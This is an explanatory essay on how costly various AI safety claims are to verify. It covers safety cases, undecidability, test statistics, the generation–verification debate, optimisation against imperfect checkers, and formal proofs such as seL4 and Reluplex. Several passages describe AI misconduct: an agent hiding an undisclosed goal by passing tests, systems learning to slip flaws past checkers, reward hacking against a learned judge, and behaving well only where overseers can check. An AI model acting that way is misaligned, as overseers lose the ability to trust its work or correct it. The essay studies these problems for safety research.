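# Which AI safety properties are cheap to verify and which need expert judgment

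## Safety claims, assessors and what a check costs

An AI safety claim is a statement about an AI system or its surroundings that someone relies on when deciding whether to train the system, deploy it or trust its work. Companies make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, auditors and customers then decide whether to believe them. The assessor is the person, team or AI system making that decision. Some claims can be settled by a cheap check, which is a procedure that gives a reliable answer for far less money and skill than it took to produce the thing checked. Other claims need expert judgment because there is no agreed procedure for checking them, so the verdict is only as reliable as the expert who gives it.

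A developer might claim that an AI agent that writes and runs code for a company passed a particular set of 500 tests and that it has no hidden goal. A clerk can check the first claim without knowing how the agent works, because each test has an expected outcome and the clerk only has to count the passes in the log. A second clerk with the same log would get the same number. It is much less clear how a clerk could check the second claim, since an agent pursuing a goal it doesn't disclose might pass all 500 tests to avoid revealing that goal. An expert could study the training data, probe the model's internals and put the agent in situations designed to expose a hidden goal, but two experts who did all of this could still disagree.

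The number of passed tests matters mainly as evidence for a larger conclusion, such as that the company can safely let the agent operate freely on its servers.

### Safety cases

The standard way for engineers to justify a conclusion like that from test results is a safety case. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claim, evidence and argument. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the agent will not delete customer data". The evidence is what establishes the facts, such as the log of 500 clean tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Here, that means explaining why clean tests in a laboratory mean no deletions on the company's machines, which the clerk can't do even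 though he or she can vouch for the log.

Safety cases come from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers work from fixed specifications and mostly know how their components fail. Lee and colleagues point out that little of this holds for modern AI. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, they often lack a correct answer to grade it against, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find it changed without notice.

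*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI safety case might use into four kinds, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (the robber is an infant).
- Control: the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring or isolation (the robber is in jail).
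- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but would not (the robber does not steal).
- Deference: credible AI advisors assert that the system is safe (the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure).

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems improve. Inability arguments eventually stop being true, and monitoring gets difficult once a system does work that people cannot easily evaluate.

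Deference differs from the other arguments because it hands the assessor's job to a machine. Clymer and colleagues think that people could verify an advisor's competence fairly easily by watching it work, but that its honesty would need a separate trustworthiness argument. But deference is most useful where people can't evaluate the work themselves. Their example is a developer who asks an AI advisor whether thousands of pages of machine-learning research show that a system is safe. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the advisor, and may understand less than it does. They discuss one proposal to proceed in small steps, with weaker trusted systems helping to build and vet slightly stronger ones, but at every step the assessor is still weaker than the system it assesses. Whether that can work depends on the kind of claim being checked and on whether checking work is easier than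 producing it, which researchers dispute.

### Existential and universal claims

Claims differ in how hard they are to verify partly because of their logical form. An existential claim states that something of a given kind exists, such as an input that makes the agent leak a password, and one confirmed example is enough to prove it. A universal claim states that nothing of that kind exists, and only a proof can establish this when nobody can examine all the possibilities.

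Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, work this out for software security, prompted by the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They start from a check that always finishes. Given a program P, an input x and a number of steps s, run P on x for s steps and see whether it has done the forbidden thing. Write Viol(P, x, s) if it has. Then there are two statements one might want to establish:

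∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), "an exploit exists"

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), "no exploit exists"

Logicians call statements of the first form Σ₁ and statements of the second form Π₁. A true Σ₁ statement has a finite witness, an object anyone can inspect to confirm the statement. Here the witness is the exploit, which can be confirmed by running it. "This theorem has a proof" is also Σ₁, and its witness is the proof, which a program can check line by line. "No exploit exists" has no such witness in general. Each passed test covers one input, so a finite list of passed tests doesn't rule out an exploit on an untested input.

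The underlying result is Alan Turing's, from 1936. If a program halts, its run demonstrates the fact, but no method can certify, for every program that runs forever, that it does. Kang and Kim carry this over to safety under mild conditions on what counts as a violation. They also deal with the hope that a clever enough searcher, say a model trained on every exploit ever written, would get round the problem. It would not. For any computable way of proposing attacks and any computable rule for giving up, there remain infinitely many unsafe programs on which the search ends with "none found". A better searcher finds more exploits on the same budget, but its silence is still not a proof. (The theorem concerns a method applied to all possible programs, so it gives no idea how often silence misleads on the programs people actually write.)

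One objection is that real computers are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check them all. Kang and Kim grant this but reply that real machines have billions of bits, so no defender could come close to checking every state.

Some programs can still be proved safe, usually by finding an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Together, these facts cover every input and every length of run. Finding the invariant may take years of skilled work, and for some safe programs no proof exists in the chosen theory. But once someone has written out a proof in full, checking it is a finite computation, so even a universal claim can become easy to check.

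The hidden goal is harder to verify. Both formulas above rely on Viol, a test that always returns yes or no. A programmer can write one for "sends the password to an outside address", but no one has an agreed one for "pursues a goal it does not disclose", so even a researcher who finds a suspicious transcript has to argue that it shows a hidden goal rather than confusion.

### Where the cost of a check lies

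To verify a safety claim, someone has to state the claim precisely, establish that the check measures it, run the check, and keep the check valid once developers start optimising the system to pass it. People tend to count only the effort of running the check, which is often the smallest of the four parts.

Stating the claim means writing a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "The agent does not leak secrets" is not yet a specification, because it leaves open whether a paraphrase counts as a leak and whether it matters if the recipient already had access. These choices change the result. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate from the same model. Proofs have this problem too, since a proof shows that a program meets its written specification,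 which may not be what the people relying on the proof had in mind.

The check requires computing time, plus wages if a person has to label each outcome. Running 500 automated tests costs almost nothing.

The link between a check and a safety claim also needs support, because assessors often have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property they care about. Clymer and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, since testing directly whether a model could develop one would be dangerous. The developer instead sets harmless stand-in tasks, such as basic questions on the subject, and must then argue that a model that fails those would also fail at the real thing. Rerunning the tasks does not supply that argument. Proofs have an equivalent problem, because a proof covers a mathematical model of the program, while the company runs the program on actual servers.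 Kang and Kim list four places where risk remains after a successful proof: this gap, the specification, the proof checker and the consistency of the theory that the proof uses.

A check becomes less informative as developers optimise against it. A developer who tunes an agent until it passes 500 known tests learns less from the pass than one who runs the same tests once on a finished system. Human review also becomes less reliable under optimisation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, observe that training a system on human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Formal proofs hold up unusually well under optimisation. If someone optimises a model to get past a sound proof checker, any proof that passes is valid, however the model came up with it.

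### What a clean test record allows

Testing can't establish that failures do not exist. It can put a ceiling on how common they are, and the calculation is short. Suppose the agent fails in none of n independent trials, and the chance of failure in each trial is p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

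Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and warns surgeons against treating a technique as safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

For the agent with 500 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which could still mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

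The 10,000 is an upper bound and a poor forecast, since the true rate could well be zero. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback caution that people who adopt the 95% bound to be conservative can make mistakes when they use it in further calculations. They advise putting everything one knows about the rate into a prior distribution, an explicit statement of belief before the test. That may be sound, but it makes the check depend on expert judgment again.

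People can also easily confuse a rate per use with the risk over a whole deployment. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a system causes a catastrophe at any time while deployed. If each of 10 million uses carried an independent chance of catastrophe, keeping the total under 0.1% would require a rate of about one in 10 billion per use. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion trials without a catastrophe.

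A clean test record is weakest as evidence when failures are rare. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate relative to a 0.5% rate to about 7% of what they were, but it cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate only to 77%.

All of these figures depend on three assumptions: the test inputs come from the same mix of situations the agent will meet in deployment, they are independent of one another, and whoever labels the outcomes recognises a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, describes two ways tests can miss a failure. Deployment queries may differ from test queries, or there may be far more of them, since test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models answer billions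 a day. The paper's method helps with the second problem. It estimates the probability of a bad output for each test query, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method still assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

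Another weakness is that developers look at their results as they go and stop when they like what they see. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before, and the bound holds even when developers stop this way. The basic version again needs inputs drawn independently from the deployment distribution and a reliable label for each output. Extensions allow for a known difference between test and use, and let a cheap AI judge replace some of the labels.

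The assumption that inputs come at random from ordinary use fails when someone attacks the agent. An attacker searches for the one input that makes it leak a password, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection. For an agent exposed to attackers, the useful claim is the universal one, that no input causes the failure.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

An assessor can count failures only if they can recognise them. Here Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether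 someone has done it well.

Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture has a bus in it, even though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The difficult ones are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong, not just imprecise. Averaging the judgments of ten imprecise reviewers tends to cancel their errors, but if all ten lean the same way, adding reviewers only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave up that belief only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A comparable judgment in AI safety is how much an experiment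 on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a larger one.

How hard a task is to supervise also depends on the supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers pick tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a novice cannot. The specialist supplies the right answer, and researchers can then measure whether a method of assistance brings the novice closer to it.

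## The general argument that checking is easier than producing

A weak assessor has some hope of verifying a stronger system's work if checking the work takes less skill than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification asymmetry, and Jan Leike based a research plan on it while he was at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposes that people build an AI system to do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then evaluate its output themselves. OpenAI set up a team to try this in 2023. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

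The plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Leike admits he can't show this directly. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many other fields, and that this is evidence about alignment research too.

### Evidence from other fields

Computer science has the most precise example. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly. One such problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, and every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest formulas. But you can quickly check whether a given setting works by substituting the values. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast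 solution method, although nobody has proved it.

Leike's other examples are less formal. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge their employees' work with much less effort than the work takes, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would otherwise be close to random.

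Some of these examples reflect a selection effect. Leike notes that a sport is only worth watching if the audience can follow it, so the popular sports are the ones that are easy to judge. Nobody picked alignment research because it was easy to judge. Leike also points out a problem with the consumer example. Buyers need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, and low-quality products often flood the market.

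Peer review is closer to the case Leike cares about. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend three hours each on it. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate for so little effort. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which makes the 77% less impressive. Committees that agree could also both be wrong. Leike claims only that checking is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

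Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is quick, but it is very hard to tell that the resulting file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and that evaluation becomes much harder when reviewers can't try the work out. If code might be malicious, they have to read it before they run it, and rewriting it might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

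The AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks along the same lines in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

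Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He counts a task as easy to verify if it has an objectively right answer and if checks take seconds, can be run on many answers at once, closely track real quality, and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that people can already check, and an automated alignment researcher might get good at writing code long before it gets good at deciding which experiments matter.

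Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Anyone with an answer key can grade a maths problem, and anyone with good test cases can grade a program. But someone who can solve the problem has to write the key first. That is worth the effort when assessors will grade thousands of answers against the same key, but not when each piece of work is new, as research tends to be.

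### Checking with help

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) expects people to need help with some of the checking. If a language model writes an entire code base, for example, a human reviewer will miss many of the bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer can confirm the bug, even if they would never have found it.

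Leike extends this into a series of levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own. They can evaluate level-two tasks with help from an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, then use the assistant trained on level two to evaluate level three, and so on. Some early evidence suggests that the first step works. People who read model-written critiques of a summary found 50% more flaws in it than people without them, although people could already do this task. He says the higher levels are much less certain because it gets hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might be better than its trainers at predicting which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those.

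Confirming a bug proves that it exists, but doesn't show that no serious bugs remain, which is what the customer wants to know. Leike acknowledges that the reviewer and the assistant together might not find everything.

To measure whether assistance helps, Leike suggests taking a real answer from a model, planting a subtle flaw in it, and showing people either the original or the altered version. The experimenter knows where the flaw is and can count how often people find it with and without help. An audience member objected that people might learn to spot signs of editing instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out.

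In the discussion of an earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike separates two versions of the claim, which differ in how much the plan requires of people. In the strong version, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good ones matters less, since the AI system can always produce more. Leike thinks this version is probably false. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He is fairly optimistic about this version.

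He also argues that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anybody else to use it. A commenter on the earlier post replied that the real danger is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography. Another added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe while being unsafe.

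### Wentworth's objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is also known for the view that verification is easier than generation. John Wentworth, who disagrees with him, thinks that this one belief explains most of the difference between their expectations about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that if people can generally verify solutions easily, then delegation works. They can hand alignment research to AI systems and keep whatever turns out to be good. They can even delegate repeatedly, with each AI system splitting its question among others until the pieces are small enough to answer at once. Wentworth gives the underlying belief a probability of about zero. (He does think there is a real chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI, but he wouldn't expect it to usually work.)

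His main evidence is the contents of his house. He thinks that if he picked an object at random, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed, that made his life worse, and that he would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects the same to happen with alignment research, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

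This is an impression rather than a survey result. Wentworth agrees that someone could test it, but says that would be a lot of work because it would mean studying many different products in depth. One commenter had the opposite experience, and found that research into popular products mostly turned up clever design that the commenter would never have thought of. The same commenter pointed out that a buyer with an hour for research wants a fridge that makes life better, and can get one even if a month of research would have found a better one. So buyers' checks on household goods are incomplete, but people still benefit a lot from buying things they couldn't make.

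Wentworth also argues that NP is the wrong comparison. To treat choosing a fridge as a problem in NP, he would need to write a formula that is true only if a given fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to do that. Even if an AI system gave him a formal proof that the fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a problem at all in the computer scientist's sense, because nobody can describe a procedure for solving it, not even a very slow one. In practice the commenter concedes Wentworth's point, because the argument from NP covers only claims that someone has specified.

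Sometimes the assessor understands the claim but lacks the information to check it. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. One of them builds a backup connector, and the product fails after launch. That worker still can't tell whether the connector was at fault, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

Outsourced software is closer to what AI systems already do. Wentworth imagines that he is building an app and a contractor sends him a big chunk of C code. He wants to know that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. He could use formal verification tools, which prove that a program meets a specification, but he says writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code. He would also expect a security expert to distrust the assumptions behind the proof. One commenter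 explained that reviewing code can be harder than writing it because programmers can stick to techniques they understand in their own code, while reviewers have to deal with whatever code they are given.

Wentworth's most general counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and stop. But Turing proved that no method can tell for every program whether it halts, so checking is impossible in general.

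The usual reply is that the assessor doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. Suppose you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. You can ask for a simpler program, or for a proof that this one halts. Similarly, if you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is almost exactly six inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Leike's encrypted dog also becomes easier to check if the sender has to supply the key.

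This reply works well when assessors know they are unsure, but it doesn't help when they are confident and wrong. A producer trying to fool the assessor will avoid borderline cases and look for work that seems obviously fine. Someone else might point out the trick, which is how Leike hopes AI assistants will help, but that doesn't address the tricks nobody finds, and it is hard to say how common those are.

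Another reply is that checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. If a proof takes 1,000 expert hours to find and 100 expert hours to review, reviewing takes a tenth of the time, but a novice still can't do it. In the discussion of Leike's earlier post, a defender of the asymmetry said that recognising a good cryptosystem is clearly easier than inventing one, even though people often make mistakes. A critic answered with AES, a widely used encryption standard. The critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes a cryptosystem good, including all the attacks to worry about. Both can be right, because each judgment may take little effort once a field has learned how to judge something. Alignment research hasn't learned this yet, or at least not in every area. Joe Carlsmith similarly says in *Video and transcript of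 talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

### What undecidability rules out

The halting example is one case of Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI safety and concludes that no universal procedure can certify that a highly capable general system is safe.

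Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search could in principle settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may be far too long to run. But the question becomes undecidable again for a universal checker, which has to cover every possible finite system.

He then considers systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in advance, for every such system, whether a safe one will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system but doesn't prevent someone from proving a particular one safe. For example, an agent might be able to rewrite all of its code except a filter on its outgoing messages. If the filter provably blocks the password, and the agent has no other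 way to send it, the proof covers every future version of the agent.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts designs like this but says they sacrifice generality. One is a monitor that restricts the agent to actions the monitor can check, which rules out anything the monitor's language can't express. Another is proof-carrying code, where the agent has to attach a proof of safety before it acts. The checker stays fast, but the agent can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Both are versions of the earlier reply, in which the checker rejects whatever it can't confirm. People can still build systems to be checked, but undecidability means that some safe and useful behaviour will fail the check. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the system.

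### Optimising against an imperfect checker

Most checks catch many flaws but miss some, and how many they miss can change once a producer adapts to the check.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 10% are flawed, and a checker catches 90% of the flawed drafts without rejecting any sound ones. It accepts 900 sound drafts and 10 flawed ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted work is flawed. Suppose the system then learns which flaws get through, so that 10% of its drafts are still flawed but the checker catches only 20% of them. The checker now accepts 80 flawed drafts along with the 900 sound ones, and the flawed share of accepted work rises to about 8.2%.

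Rejections fall from 90 to 20, so an assessor who judged quality by the rejection rate would mistakenly conclude that the drafts had improved. Even more flawed work is accepted if flawed drafts are also easier to write and the system starts to produce them more often. If half of its drafts are flawed and the checker still catches 20% of those, about 44% of the accepted work is flawed.

One of the main disagreements under Leike's earlier post is about how much this matters for alignment research. A critic argued that far more proposals look good to a human reviewer than are good, so a system that searches for proposals reviewers will approve will mostly find bad ones. A defender replied that the same is true of proposals by people, who still get good work out of each other. The defender, who like the critic had no data, thought that fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work when the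 evaluation is short, but that doing good work quickly becomes the easier option when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) present some evidence in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, mostly from small experiments. They require a verifier to be sound, so that what it accepts is right, and checking to take far less effort than generating. The verifier must also be robust under optimisation, so that a producer trained against it can't systematically get credit for false claims. They argue that only formal settings, such as proof checkers, running programs and the rules of games, currently meet all three requirements, and that human raters and AI judges fail on robustness under enough optimisation pressure.

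Their basic test is best-of-N selection, where a system generates N candidates and keeps the one that the checker scores highest. A larger N puts more pressure on the checker. In the simplest mathematical model, the checker's score and the true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ, and

expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

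A checker with ρ = 0.5 therefore gets half the benefit a perfect checker would get from the same drafts. It needs about 32 drafts to match a perfect checker choosing among 4, and more than 2,500 to match one choosing among 16.

Experiments show that selecting from more candidates with a poor checker can make the result worse, whereas in this model it is only wasteful. Reddy M and Karmakar set 60 small programming puzzles in a language with six instructions. One checker ran each program and counted how many of eight test cases it passed. The other had learned from examples to score programs by the instructions they contained, without running them. With one candidate, both averaged a true score of 0.079 out of 1. With 2,048 candidates, the checker that ran the programs reached 0.831. The true score of the programs the learned checker chose rose until about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104,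 while the scores it gave them kept rising.

A larger replication, with about 10 billion possible programs, only partly reproduced that collapse. The weak checker levelled off at around 0.19, and a stronger learned checker was still improving at 4,096 candidates, although it achieved only 59% of what a perfect checker would have. So an imperfect checker doesn't always become useless as the number of candidates grows, and a better one keeps improving results for longer. The simple formula also failed where its assumptions didn't hold, overestimating the benefit in the larger puzzles and underestimating it for real AI judges.

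The tests with real language models suggest that a producer can mislead a judge without intending to. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct. They got much worse results by taking 32 honest attempts at each problem and picking the one an AI judge overrated most. The judge scored these attempts 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, since they used the true scores to find the overrated attempts, but it shows that ordinary variation among honest attempts produces plenty of errors that can be selected.

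They also trained a small language model on programming problems, using a learned checker as the reward. When the checker stayed fixed, its scores rose while the true score, measured by running the code, climbed to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. When they updated the checker every 25 steps, using results from running 10% of the recent programs, the true score ended at 0.397. When they ran all of the recent programs, it ended at 0.460. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that updating the checker with a modest number of real outcomes can prevent most of the damage. For a claim like "this model has no hidden goal", it isn't clear where the real outcomes would come from.

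### When checking should be easier

The arguments on both sides suggest four conditions under which an assessor can expect checking to be easier than producing.

- Someone can say what counts as success in terms that the assessor can apply. Wentworth's fridge fails here.
- The producer can hand over something that lets the assessor confirm the claim directly, like a proof or an input that triggers a bug.
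- The assessor can afford to reject whatever he or she can't confirm, which means that easier candidates exist and that nobody is forced to accept the work to meet a deadline.
- The check still works on candidates that someone has selected for passing it. Either it never passes bad work, or someone keeps comparing its verdicts with real outcomes and correcting it.

A machine-checked proof should do well on all four if the specification is right, but a claim that a model has no hidden goal does poorly on the first.

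## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it assumes

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail for a computer program, called a proof checker, to confirm every step. It can settle even a claim about every possible case, such as "this program never crashes". Researchers have proved properties of an operating-system kernel and of small neural networks, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with machine-checkable proofs. All of these proofs still depend on assumptions that the proof checker doesn't verify, and on someone having written down the right statement to prove.

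### An operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that a small kernel of that name does only what its specification allows. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

Their specification describes what happens each time a program asks the kernel for something, but leaves out how the kernel does it. To connect it to the C code, they defined which states of the running code match which states of the specification, and proved that every step preserves the match. If the code is in state s, the specification is in a matching state σ, and the code moves to s′, then the specification must allow a move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. By induction, the specification allows everything the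 code does.

The proof covers any program that runs on top of the kernel, because it allows for such a program doing anything to the memory it can reach. It would therefore cover an AI agent running as an ordinary program, without anyone needing to understand the agent. But it would only establish that the agent can't crash the kernel or make it break its specification.

Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel and about 20 proving it correct. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 went into the seL4 proof itself. They expected the proof for a second kernel to take about 6. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages.

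People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. Isabelle can also export a proof so that a small, separate program can check it again. The hard part was finding more than 150 invariants, the properties that every step of the program being verified has to preserve, but someone who couldn't have found any of them can still rerun the check.

Students using the kernel and engineers moving it to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification was under way, and the verification exposed another 144. Many were typos, but Klein and colleagues say that even simple mistakes were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. An earlier stage of the proof had also led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in a more detailed version of it. About half of these changes involved bugs in the algorithms or the design.

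Experts wrote the first version of the specification, but it was still wrong in many places. Trying to prove things about it exposed the mistakes that led to a contradiction or a failed step. A mistake shared by the specification and the code would survive, and Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is about a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people have a better chance of getting it right. The proof also rules out whole classes of bugs, such as infinite loops inside the kernel.

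The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the management of the processor's caches, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. Researchers have since removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the binary code the processor runs behaves as the C code specifies, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* mentions later extensions to system start-up and to more kinds of processor. But Trustworthy Systems still lists the assembly code as an assumption, and warns that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel.

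Re-verifying a program after a change can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a simple new function in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and took about a person-year to re-verify. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so a proof about the old weights may be of little use for the new ones.

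### A neural network for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of an early prototype made of 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers about the encounter and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

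One property is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards it. Katz and colleagues wrote this as a range for each input:

- distance to the other aircraft: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- direction of the other aircraft: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, where 0 is straight ahead
- heading of the other aircraft: ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, where π is the exact opposite direction
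- own speed: at least 980 feet per second
- speed of the other aircraft: at least 960 feet per second

The forbidden output is a set of scores in which "clear of conflict" is the lowest. Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex that searches the specified input ranges for an input that produces this output. It took just under eight hours to show that no such input exists for any of the 42 networks to which the property applies.

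This is difficult because each network has 300 hidden nodes, called ReLUs, that compute max(0, x). If you know which nodes output zero and which pass their input through, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can solve it quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex guesses a node's state only after other ways of fixing it have failed several times, and it needed about 52,000 guesses for all 42 networks.

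No method is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone can confirm a violating input by running the network on it. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, which they proved by turning logical formulas into networks. Take a formula with n clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true, such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not c" as 1 − c. If the three conditions in a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

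y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if any of the conditions is true and 0 if none is. The last node adds up the results for all the clauses, so the network can output n only if some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. (Extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Anyone with a fast way to tell whether a network can produce a given output could therefore solve satisfiability, the problem from the previous section that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

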